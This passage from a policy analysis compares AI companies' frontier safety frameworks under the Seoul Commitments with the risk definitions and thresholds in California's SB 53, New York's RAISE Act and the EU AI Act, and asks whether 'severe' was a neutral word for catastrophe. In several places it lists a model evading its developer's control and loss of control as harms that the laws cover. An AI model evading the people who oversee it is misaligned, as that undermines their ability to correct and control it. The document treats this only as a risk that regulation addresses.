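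The figures are also out of date. METR used the versions in force in late 2025, when Anthropic still pledged to pause and Meta still promised to "stop development". Both companies have since weakened those promises, while xAI has added a condition on development. Comparing documents also cannot show whether a company would actually stop when its own rules required it.

### The eight signatories without a framework

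METR (2025) had already counted the same twelve companies in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Several of them revised their frameworks over the next nine months, but METR's total did not change. The eight signatories METR did not count were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

Two of the eight had published something. IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), published on 7 February, just before the Paris summit, describes how the company already governs its use of AI and claims that this "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a web page that tracks such frameworks, did not count IBM's document as one because it summarised general practices without setting out how IBM would manage severe risks.

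Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers AI that runs on consumer devices. It aims to protect users' privacy, keep products reliable and reduce the risk of malicious attacks. These aims are sensible for a company that sells phones and televisions, but they don't address risks as severe as biological weapons. Samsung's *AI Ethics* presents the framework as fulfilling the "Seoul AI Business Pledge", which the company says it joined in May 2024, so it is unclear whether Samsung also considers the framework its answer to paragraph II. METR's December comparison doesn't include the IBM and Samsung documents in the twelve, but a footnote mentions them as "similar documents" published in response to the Commitments.

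In early 2025, METR's page listed the other six as companies that had agreed to the Commitments but not yet published a framework, and none of them was among the twelve that had one in December. The six include all three Chinese signatories. Nine of the eleven American signatories had a framework by December, compared with three of the nine from other countries (Cohere, Naver and G42).

A company might argue that it owed no framework because it had no frontier models. Samsung, for example, could argue this about the AI in its televisions. But NVIDIA published a framework despite being in this position. The argument also holds only as long as the company has no frontier models, which outsiders cannot easily check if it publishes neither its reasoning nor its test results. European Union law now also requires a framework from developers of the most capable models sold there.

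These companies faced no penalty under the Commitments for missing the deadline. They had done less than Cohere to keep their promise, but they were also less open to criticism of their thresholds, because they had published none. Anyone can point out weaknesses in Cohere's published rule about regressions.

### Can a broad framework comply with paragraph II?

The commitments do not define "severe", so including discrimination does not by itself break the promise. Researchers at Berkeley have also argued for a broad reading. A company could set a testable threshold for discrimination and explain it with examples, in line with paragraph II.

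For example, a company could promise to withdraw a recruitment model if it recommended applicants from one ethnic group at least two percentage points less often than equally qualified applicants from another. An auditor could test this by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in details suggesting the applicant's ethnicity. If the gap were three points, the company would correct and retest the model, and release it only if the gap had fallen below two. People would know what the company considered intolerable, even if they might dispute the choice of two points. This threshold is clearer than Google's "additional expected harm at severe scale", though Google's phrase applies to much worse dangers.

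Neither Cohere nor NVIDIA has set a threshold at which risk becomes intolerable. Cohere's bright line is testable in principle, but it compares a model with its predecessor instead of with a level of risk Cohere would refuse to accept. If the predecessor was already too dangerous, an equally dangerous successor would pass. NVIDIA measures risk on a numerical scale but doesn't specify which score is too high.

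Leaving out a danger is a separate problem. Paragraph II covers the severe risks that a model poses, so a company whose model could help someone make a biological weapon should have a threshold for that, whatever other thresholds it sets. Cohere could reply that its models pose no such risk to its business customers. That would be easier to believe if Cohere tested for the capability. Its customers can also run the models on their own computers, where Cohere can't access their data and has to rely on them to watch for misuse.

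The same objection applies to narrow frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta set no threshold for large-scale unlawful discrimination in the frameworks they wrote to satisfy the Commitments, which is a gap if such discrimination is a severe risk. They deal with it under other policies, but they committed in paragraph II to set thresholds, and a general policy against bias need not contain one. A missing threshold for weapons is still more dangerous, because a company can correct a biased model after people complain.

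As written, most of the narrow frameworks come closer to meeting paragraph II than Cohere's does, because they identify a point at which a dangerous model needs new safeguards. Naver's is an exception, since it covers a narrow list of dangers but, by METR's count, sets no capability thresholds. Cohere could keep its list of harms and comply far better by stating how much risk of each would be too much.

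## How laws in California, New York and the European Union define the harm

California put figures on the harm in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025, sixteen months after Seoul. The law defines "catastrophic risk" in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. New York adopted the same definition in March 2026, in a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's law contains no such figures, but it lets a regulator take a dangerous model off the market. In all three places, companies still set their own thresholds.

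### California's definition, element by element

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. A catastrophic risk must first be "foreseeable and material", so a company need not plan for dangers that are trivially small or that nobody could have anticipated. The law gives no probability, unlike HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people, which includes a frequency. Lawyers could therefore argue about whether a model that raises the yearly chance of an attack only from 0.1% to 0.11% meets the definition.

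The risk can come from a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. This covers models the company never releases, including one whose weights a thief copies from its servers.

The company's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm. It does not have to be the only cause or the direct cause, so the law avoids the difficulties with Anthropic's 2023 definition. If two equally helpful models are on the market, both developers can contribute materially to the same attack.

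Serious injuries count the same as deaths, so an attack that blinded 51 people and killed nobody would qualify. Damage to tangible or intangible property counts, but a fall in the value of shares does not. A cyberattack that destroyed $300 million of equipment and reduced the victim's stock market value by $5 billion would therefore not qualify.

All of this harm must arise from a "single incident", so the law excludes slow harms, such as the bad medical advice in the earlier example, no matter how many people die. The law does not define "incident". If malicious software spread through thousands of companies over three months, a court would have to decide whether that was one incident or thousands.

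Finally, the incident must involve a model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The list does not include manipulation or cyberattacks that a person directs. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital network, checking and approving each step, and 60 patients died, the attack would probably fall outside the definition because the model had human oversight.

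That gap is hard to reconcile with the reasons for the list. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the definition follows advice from the governor's expert working group to focus on marginal risk. The committee argues that each item on the list once required expert knowledge, but a model that lets an unskilled criminal direct a sophisticated cyberattack also replaces that kind of knowledge.

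The law also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, from harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and from information that is already publicly available in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A company therefore cannot excuse its model's answers on the grounds that a competitor's model gives the same ones. Meta's 2026 framework has a similar rule, which removes one source of risk creep.

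### What California leaves to the company

The main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not set these thresholds, and according to the committee's analysis, it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose.

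Two companies could measure how many novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help, and one could set its threshold at 10% and the other at 60%. Both can comply with SB 53, because the law's figure of 50 people determines which dangers the framework must discuss, not how much help a model may give. SB 53 does not require a company to decide that a risk is intolerable or to withhold a model because of it.

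The law makes a company's own promises enforceable, so a company that promises in its framework to stop at a threshold and then carries on has broken the law. A large developer that fails to comply with its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The same maximum applies to misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

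Under SB 53, a company can still change its promises, but it must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic supported the bill, and argued in a letter quoted by the committee that without it, laboratories could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety programmes. Less than two months after the law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause and published its reasons, as the law requires. SB 53 may even encourage companies to promise less, because doing so reduces what they can be fined for.

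The $1 million penalty is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million and 0.005% for one that brings in $20 billion. The bill originally set a maximum of $10 million and required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed both in response to opposition.

SB 53 is narrower than the California bill it replaced, SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

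### New York from "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

New York's legislature passed a ban like the one Newsom had vetoed. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original version of the RAISE Act, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

"Unreasonable" is no more precise than "intolerable", but the company would not have made the final decision on its meaning. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction as well as a fine. The ban covered deployment but not development, so it was narrower than paragraph IV of the Commitments.

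According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed those changes into law on 27 March 2026. The changes replaced almost the whole text. The current version is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | Original version | Amended version |
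|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more people | More than 50 people |
| Financial damage | At least $1 billion, to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion, to property, excluding the value of shares |
| Must the harm come from one incident? | No | Yes |
| Ban on deploying models that pose too much risk | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million for a first violation, then $30 million | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

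The new definition looks stricter because it roughly halves the number of victims required. Under the original law, an attack that killed 70 people and did little damage to property would not have counted as critical harm. The new definition also has a simpler test of responsibility. When a criminal misused a model, the original law attributed the harm to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the crime was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The amended definition requires only a foreseeable risk and a material contribution.

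Even so, the original version restrained companies more. It used the figure of 100 people to define which models nobody could release, whereas the amended version uses the figure of 50 to define what companies must write about. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, notes that companies must now publish a "framework", the term California uses, instead of a safety protocol. As in California, companies define the thresholds in their own frameworks.

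The amended Act no longer prohibits releasing a model that is too dangerous. It still bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which covers matters such as the developer's owners and contact details. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

New York requires more than California in some respects. Companies must describe their thresholds "in detail" and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. These incidents include any loss of control that injures someone, so companies must report some events that fall far below the 50-person figure.

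New York has also created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust to oversee the law. The office has opened its registration portal, and the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review companies' frameworks. The reviewers may be able to show that a threshold is vague or badly justified. They will have no legal standard for deciding that it is too high, although the office can make rules to implement the Act.

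### "Systemic risk" in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the businesses and products that depend on a model. The impact can come from a model's wide reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

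The EU AI Act's definition is much broader than California's. It has no list of causes and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. Because it includes fundamental rights, it could cover large-scale discrimination, as NVIDIA's framework does. But the Act does not specify how much harm makes an impact "significant", so companies and regulators can disagree about which harms qualify.

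The EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Californian working group, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, noted that the EU can also consider other evidence, such as a model's capabilities and number of users. A scientific panel can alert regulators to a dangerous model that falls below the EU threshold.

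The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to do so. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

The Code's chapter on safety and security is the closest official counterpart to paragraphs II to IV. A company that signs it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other risks. For each risk, it normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then explains how it uses the tiers, with a safety margin, to decide whether the risk is acceptable.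 It may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable.

Again with invented figures, suppose a company bases its tiers on the share of novices who complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help.

| Tier | Novices who succeed | The company's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 10% | Ordinary safeguards are enough |
| 2 | 10% to 40% | The risk is acceptable only with strong safeguards |
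| 3 | More than 40% | The risk is unacceptable with any safeguards the company now has |

The company's current model scores 25%, which puts it in tier 2. The company must still define tier 3, so that outsiders with access to the framework can see in advance where it expects to stop. With a safety margin of five percentage points, the company would treat any score above 35% as tier 3. If its next model scored 36%, it could not go ahead until it had better safeguards and could show that they made the risk acceptable.

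The requirement to include a tier not yet reached addresses a weakness in frameworks such as Anthropic's, which never clearly defined its fourth safety level. But a company using the Code still chooses the 40% figure and decides how much risk is acceptable. It could choose 80% instead if it thought it could defend that to the Commission.

### Who signed the Code, and what the Commission can enforce

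When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, eight of the twenty companies in the Seoul Commitments had signed the whole Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta publicly refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The other ten were not on the list.

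Two of the eight, IBM and Mistral AI, were among the companies that METR found had no framework at the end of 2025. The Code requires one from any company that signs the safety chapter and has a model with systemic risk. Cohere had objected to frameworks that start with weapons and loss of control, but it signed the Code, which starts with much the same list.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, require a company to reduce a systemic risk, and order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

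These powers apply to Meta as well as to the companies that signed the Code, because the Commission enforces the Act rather than the Code. As under the Commitments, a company first judges whether a risk is acceptable, but under the Act the Commission can disagree and act on its own view.

| | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The same | No figure |
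| Who sets the threshold | The company | The company | The company, but the Commission can challenge its judgement |
| Whether an official can stop a model because of its risk | Not under SB 53 | Not under the RAISE Act | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Are fixed figures a good idea?

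Any fixed figure is somewhat arbitrary. An attack with 51 victims is hardly worse than one with 50, and no calculation shows that harm becomes catastrophic at either number. In California and New York, the figure only determines which dangers a framework must cover, so the arbitrariness is less serious than it would be if the figure determined whether a company could release a model. Few companies will be able to predict an attack's toll precisely enough for one victim to matter, and a company worried about the boundary can include the danger.

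Figures also miss harms that are hard to count, such as the manipulation of an election, which neither state's definition would cover. The European definition can cover it, but relies on a vague word like "significant". Legislators could combine the two approaches by setting figures for deaths and damage and describing other harms in words.

Inflation would also gradually extend the definition to smaller disasters. At 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years would be worth about $740 million in today's money. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but not its definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new office can recommend changes to any part of the Act in its annual reports, which begin in 2028.

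Business groups also objected to SB 53's $500 million revenue limit. In a letter quoted in the committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that small companies can build dangerous models too, and gave DeepSeek as an example. This is a reasonable point, and the legislature accepted in the law itself that smaller developers might need further legislation. The same groups wanted a clearer standard for when employees could report a danger, because they considered terms such as "specific and substantial danger" too subjective.

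None of the objections quoted in the analysis concerns the figures of 50 people or $1 billion, perhaps because those figures do not restrict what companies can release. xAI replaced its own figures with California's within three months of the law's passage. Companies seem to have accepted a common figure for the size of the harm fairly easily, which weakens one defence of the loose wording at Seoul, that they could never have agreed on a number. No legislature has yet set a limit on the probability of such a disaster that a company may impose on everyone else, which is a harder number to set.

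## Whether "severe and large-scale" was a neutral name for catastrophe

California's law defines a risk as "catastrophic" if it could lead to an incident with 51 victims, while OpenAI calls harm "severe" only when it affects thousands of people. The companies and ministers at Seoul chose "severe" and gave no figure. They may have wanted a politer word for catastrophe, or one that also covered other kinds of harm.

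The choice mattered because people in AI policy disagree about which risks deserve attention. Some stress the harm that AI already does, such as wrongful arrests, unfair prison sentences and biased lending. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, warn that a narrow focus on weapons and futuristic abilities sidelines these harms and lets the industry avoid responsibility for them. Others stress possible future disasters, such as a pandemic, because these cannot be reversed in the way that a bank can correct a biased model after customers complain. A promise to limit "catastrophic" risks would have favoured the second group. "Severe" suited both, because it can describe imprisonment because of a faulty algorithm as well as injury from a nerve agent.

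### From "catastrophic" to "severe"

In November 2023, governments including those of the United States, China and the United Kingdom signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The texts from Seoul, six months later, contain neither "catastrophic" nor "large-scale". The Commitments, as the UK government published them, use "severe" three times, to describe the risks that safety frameworks should focus on, the risks that need thresholds, and the "severe and novel threats" that companies should look for when they attack their own models. The Ministerial Statement, in the Australian government's copy, uses the word eight times. The declaration that national leaders signed on the first day of the summit does not use it, and refers only to a "broad range of risks".

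Neither the companies' text nor the ministers' text explains the choice of "severe", so any account of the motive has to rely on the wording and on how people used "severe" before and afterwards.

Both halves of the phrase "severe and large-scale" were in use before Seoul. Anthropic defined catastrophic risk in September 2023 as a risk of "large-scale devastation", and Google DeepMind wrote of "severe" harm in the framework it published four days before the summit. Later documents used the two terms together. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described safety frameworks as extra scrutiny for "the most severe, large-scale risks", and Meta opened its 2026 framework with a similar phrase.

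Adding "large-scale" to "severe" narrows the meaning. A patient who loses a leg because of a chatbot's bad advice has suffered severe harm, but not on a large scale. The full phrase covers only harm that is both grave and widespread, which is close to what most people mean by a catastrophe.

California's expert working group used "severe" more broadly. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warned of "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms" (quoted in *California Takes Another Crack at Regulating AI*). The words "in some cases" imply that people can recover from some severe harms. The law California had adopted by the end of September 2025 used the term "catastrophic risk" instead.

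### The case that "severe" meant catastrophic

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report supports the view that the two words are synonyms. It lists four features of the risks for which a safety framework is especially valuable. One is "Severity and Scale", which it explains as "catastrophic potential". Elsewhere it calls the same risks "large-scale", "severe" and "extreme", with no sign that the terms differ in meaning.

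The table sets out the four features, with an invented example of a harm that each one tends to exclude.

| Feature | What the Forum means | A harm it tends to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened marginal risk | The model creates a new danger or makes an old one much worse than tools such as search engines do | Scam emails no better than those criminals already write |
| Severity and scale | Severe harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars | A chatbot encourages one vulnerable person to commit suicide |
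| Credibility | There is a believable path to extreme harm, even if it is unlikely | A disaster that nobody can explain step by step |
| Velocity and irreversibility | The effects could be instant, or irreversible once they start | Job losses that build up over years while governments can still respond |

Harm from discrimination does not easily meet most of these criteria. Suppose a model that banks use to assess loans wrongly rejects 200,000 applicants from ethnic minorities over three years, and each loses $10,000 as a result. The harm is credible, because researchers have documented similar cases. But the total loss is $2 billion, well short of tens of billions. Older credit-scoring software may have been just as biased, in which case the model adds little harm. The banks could also correct the model and reconsider the applications, although that would not help a family that had already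 lost its home.

Some slow harms could still fit these features, because the Forum wrote "instantaneous *or* potentially irreversible". Lasting damage to a country's democracy might qualify even if it took a decade. But the Forum does not list such damage among the areas where it sees consensus, which are weapons, advanced cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously against people's intentions. Every member's framework covers at least two of those areas.

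The Forum justifies being selective on the grounds that its members have other policies for the wider range of AI risks, and that ordinary methods may not be enough for a disaster that arrives without warning. It also argues that countries generally agree about the dangers that safety frameworks cover, and sometimes have treaties on them, whereas culture may affect how people see other AI harms. Most governments do object to nerve agents, and they disagree far more about what counts as unfair treatment or harmful speech.

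The Commitments themselves provide some support for the narrow reading. Companies promise "to prioritize research on societal risks", but in the list of existing good practices, apart from the thresholds in paragraph II. If the drafters had considered societal risks severe, one might expect that paragraph to mention them. This evidence is fairly weak, because "societal" describes what a harm affects and "severe" describes how bad it is, so a risk can be both. Research may also be a sensible first step towards a threshold.

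The behaviour of the largest companies is better evidence. Anthropic offered a policy on catastrophic harm to meet the Commitments, and OpenAI moved from "catastrophic risk" to "severe harm" without treating the new term as covering a different subject. But only six of the twenty signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belonged to the Forum when it published its report, thirteen months after Seoul. The report shows what "severe" had come to mean to those six, which may not be what all twenty had agreed to.

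### The case for a wider meaning

The ministers' text offers some support for a broader reading. In the paragraph on chemical and biological weapons, the ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with international law, and listed human rights law alongside the weapons treaties. Paragraph II of the Commitments asks companies to align their thresholds with relevant agreements that their home governments have joined. Many of those governments have joined treaties against racial discrimination, so a company could reasonably decide that its thresholds should cover such discrimination.

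In February 2025, Raman and colleagues defined intolerable risks much more broadly, as risks of severe harm to public safety or human rights, of inequality or economic loss, or of "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The harm may come from deliberate misuse, a fault in the model, or an unintended chain of events. Their eight categories include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human oversight, but also discrimination, toxic content and socioeconomic disruption.

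By their own account, they had started with a narrower definition that covered only what malicious people could do with a model's capabilities. They published a first draft with this definition in November 2024, after a discussion in Berkeley, then held an online workshop on 16 December and received comments by email. Based on input from the participants and recent policy documents, such as the second draft of the European Union's Code of Practice, they concluded that the most probable harm would build up gradually as hospitals, employers and other important institutions adopted AI. They added risks that do not depend on a dangerous capability, along with case studies to show that their approach could work in practice.

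The final version of the Code differs from their position because it does not include discrimination among the four risks that companies must consider in every case.

### A threshold for discrimination

Under the recommendation on discrimination, a model crosses the threshold if its bias in tests exceeds "acceptable industry standards" for fairness and this leads to a substantial disparity in outcomes or in how well the model works for different groups. Raman and colleagues also recommend regular audits that compare outcomes between groups, to catch effects that accumulate over time.

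A footnote gives a rough guide to what counts as a disparity. The auditor divides one group's success rate by another's, and a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little difference. If a model approves 60% of loan applications from one group and 45% from another, the ratio is 0.75, which is outside that range.

The ratio is meaningful only if the auditor also checks combinations of characteristics. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 loan applications from each of four groups, with these invented approval rates.

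| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic group A | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Ethnic group B | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Both ethnic groups together | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The model treats half the applicants much worse than the other half. Women in group A, for example, succeed only 0.71 times as often as women in group B. An auditor who compares men with women, or one ethnic group with the other, gets a ratio of exactly 1 and misses this.

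This gives companies something they can measure, but it has two weaknesses. "Acceptable industry standards" could slip if every developer's models became more biased. And a disparity in real outcomes appears only after banks have started using the model, whereas Raman and colleagues want thresholds that prevent harm. A developer could reduce the second problem by testing the model on invented applications before release.

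The footnote also suggests calling a group "large-scale" if it contains more than 5,000 people. The Frontier Model Forum uses "large-scale" for economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. A company could harm more than 5,000 people while causing far less economic damage than that.

### Whether broad thresholds can work

One objection is that a definition this broad makes thresholds unworkable. A company has to test whether a model has reached a threshold, which is difficult even for the dangers most people agree on. Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds in principle but accept that they are harder to use than capability thresholds. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, consulted 166 experts in the months after Seoul because it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. Including inequality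 and changes in social norms makes thresholds harder to set and test.

The Berkeley recommendations support this, because their thresholds are vaguer for risks that don't involve weapons. A model's help with a chemical or biological attack is intolerable if, at any relevant stage, it raises the attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 35%. Raman and colleagues call this effect "substantial" and set the limit there to leave a margin of safety before it becomes "severe". For socioeconomic disruption, the threshold is a system that can displace "a substantial number of jobs" without adequate protection for workers, leaving large groups with no means of living. No laboratory test could show that a single model had reached that threshold, since it depends on what employers, governments and other developers do.

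Raman and colleagues reply that companies should aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds and err on the side of safety where data are scarce. Waiting for better evidence would mean responding to some disasters only after they had happened. They also do not expect every threshold to halt a model's development. They would keep a model that often gives false information out of sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis but allow other uses. This is compatible with paragraph IV, because restricting a model's uses is a mitigation, and a company may continue if its mitigations keep the risk below the threshold.

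The reply is convincing for discrimination, which a developer can measure and act on, but less so for misinformation. Raman and colleagues report that experts commonly consider the persuasive effects of current models unacceptable already, and they wonder whether it is too late to set a threshold. If current models are already past the threshold, companies would have to find an effective mitigation or withdraw models that hundreds of millions of people use. Few companies would sign a commitment on those terms, and one that did would probably choose a threshold its models had not yet reached.

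*How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, published in Tech Policy Press, criticised companies' frameworks for being ambiguous and differing in scope, but acknowledged that measuring meaningful thresholds was one of the challenges.

British emergency planning suggests a possible solution to the problem. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) separates acute risks, such as a terrorist attack or a flood, from chronic ones that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. It scores acute risks from 1 to 5 and assesses chronic ones differently. It classes the evolving impact of AI as chronic, along with climate change and resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs. Officials responsible for each acute risk must also show how chronic risks could make it worse, for example how AI could make cyberattacks faster and easier.

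AI companies could make a similar division, setting thresholds for sudden disasters and publishing regular assessments of slow harms. But those assessments alone would not satisfy paragraph II, which requires thresholds for any severe risk, however slowly the harm develops.

### One attack under different definitions

Severe harms are not generally smaller than catastrophic ones, as they should be if "severe" were the milder word. For example, suppose a small group uses a model's expert advice to make a chemical weapon and releases it at a port, killing 300 people, seriously injuring nobody else, and doing $5 billion of damage to ships, buildings and cargo.

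The National Risk Register has five levels of impact: minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the moderate level goes up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. The attack exceeds that but is below the catastrophic level, so it counts as "significant".

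| Definition | Amount of harm | Does the attack reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" in California's law and New York's amended law | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Yes |
| "Critical harm" in the original New York Act | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Yes |
| The harm that xAI focused on in August 2025 | More than 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage | Yes |
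| "Significant" impact in the National Risk Register | Above "moderate" but below "catastrophic" | Yes |
| "Catastrophic" impact in the National Risk Register | More than 1,000 deaths, or tens of billions of pounds in damage | No |
| "Severe harm" in OpenAI's 2025 framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No |
| "Catastrophic risk" in Anthropic's 2023 policy | Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No |

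Some definitions don't clearly include or exclude the attack. The Frontier Model Forum requires severe harm to "many people" or tens of billions of dollars in damage. The attack does less damage than that, and it is unclear whether 300 people count as "many". OpenAI's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk is unclear for the same reason, since it referred to "many individuals". HSE's limit for industrial sites covers accidents of this size, but it also depends on how often they are likely to happen. The current definitions from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and the European Union contain no figures to compare.

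The same attack is therefore catastrophic under California's definition and significant on the British register, but falls short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If it had killed 1,500 people, it would have been catastrophic on the British register too, but still short of OpenAI's "thousands". If it had killed 60 people and done little damage, it would still have been catastrophic under California's definition, but no higher than moderate on the British register for deaths and cost. On the lowest reading of "thousands", OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is about 40 times as many victims as California's threshold for catastrophic risk.

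Within a single document, the words usually rank harms. British planners put "significant" below "catastrophic", and Google puts "significant" below "severe". The order is not consistent between documents, partly because their definitions have different purposes. California's figure determines which dangers a company must write about, so legislators had reason to set it low. OpenAI's figure helps select the few dangers the company will track most closely. The British register helps the government prepare for emergencies across the country.

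The British ratings also depend on more than deaths and money. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials score each kind of impact from 0 to 5 by its scope, scale and duration, then combine the scores. The impacts include effects on essential services, security and the environment, so a long closure of the port could raise the overall rating.

AI companies often treat a danger as severe because of the kind of weapon involved, while British officials rate it by the consequences they expect. According to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, an earlier edition rated small attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as "limited", a level below cyberattacks on infrastructure. Amazon's threshold seems to cover any such weapon.

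### Three ways of being neutral

Whether "severe" was neutral depends on what it was supposed to be neutral about.

"Severe" on its own was largely neutral in meaning. The Commitments do not limit severe risks to catastrophes, so Cohere and NVIDIA could include discrimination without contradicting the text. Nor was "severe" a euphemism for a particular number of deaths, since such words are not used to rank harms consistently. But once the Frontier Model Forum had explained severity and scale as "catastrophic potential", its members were using "severe and large-scale" as another name for catastrophe.

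"Severe" was politically neutral in that people who worry about present harms and people who worry about future disasters could both accept it. The need for a softer word is less clear. China and the United States had both signed a text containing "catastrophic" at Bletchley six months earlier, and the British government uses the word routinely. In its 2026 guide, for example, it puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic within five years at 5% to 25%. One possible explanation is that governments at Bletchley only had to acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen, whereas companies at Seoul had to promise to prevent something. A company might be more willing to make that promise if the wording was less alarming.

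"Severe" was not neutral between the companies and the people their models might harm, because each company could decide for itself what the word meant. Raman and colleagues cite research that says people who make a decision see a possible harm as a risk, while those who have to live with the decision see it as a danger. Their paper also cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. Even the Frontier Model Forum accepts that companies cannot decide by themselves how to weigh risks against benefits, and that the decision requires public debate.

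"Severe" was not neutral in practice, because it drew more attention to some harms than to others. Most of the frameworks that companies published after Seoul concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies set capability thresholds and special tests for these dangers, and some also set conditions for stopping development. They mostly address discrimination and the spread of false information through general policies.

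The wording only partly explains why the frameworks were narrow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had chosen nearly the same dangers before the summit, and other companies copied their approach. "Catastrophic" would probably have narrowed the frameworks further, since Cohere and NVIDIA would have found it much harder to present biased hiring as part of their response to the commitments.

There are also good reasons to give some dangers priority. Promising to stop development makes most sense for harm that nobody can reverse, and a company with limited staff should probably test whether its model could help someone cause a pandemic before it tests for unfair loan decisions. But those reasons don't justify setting no threshold at all for harm that is easier to correct.
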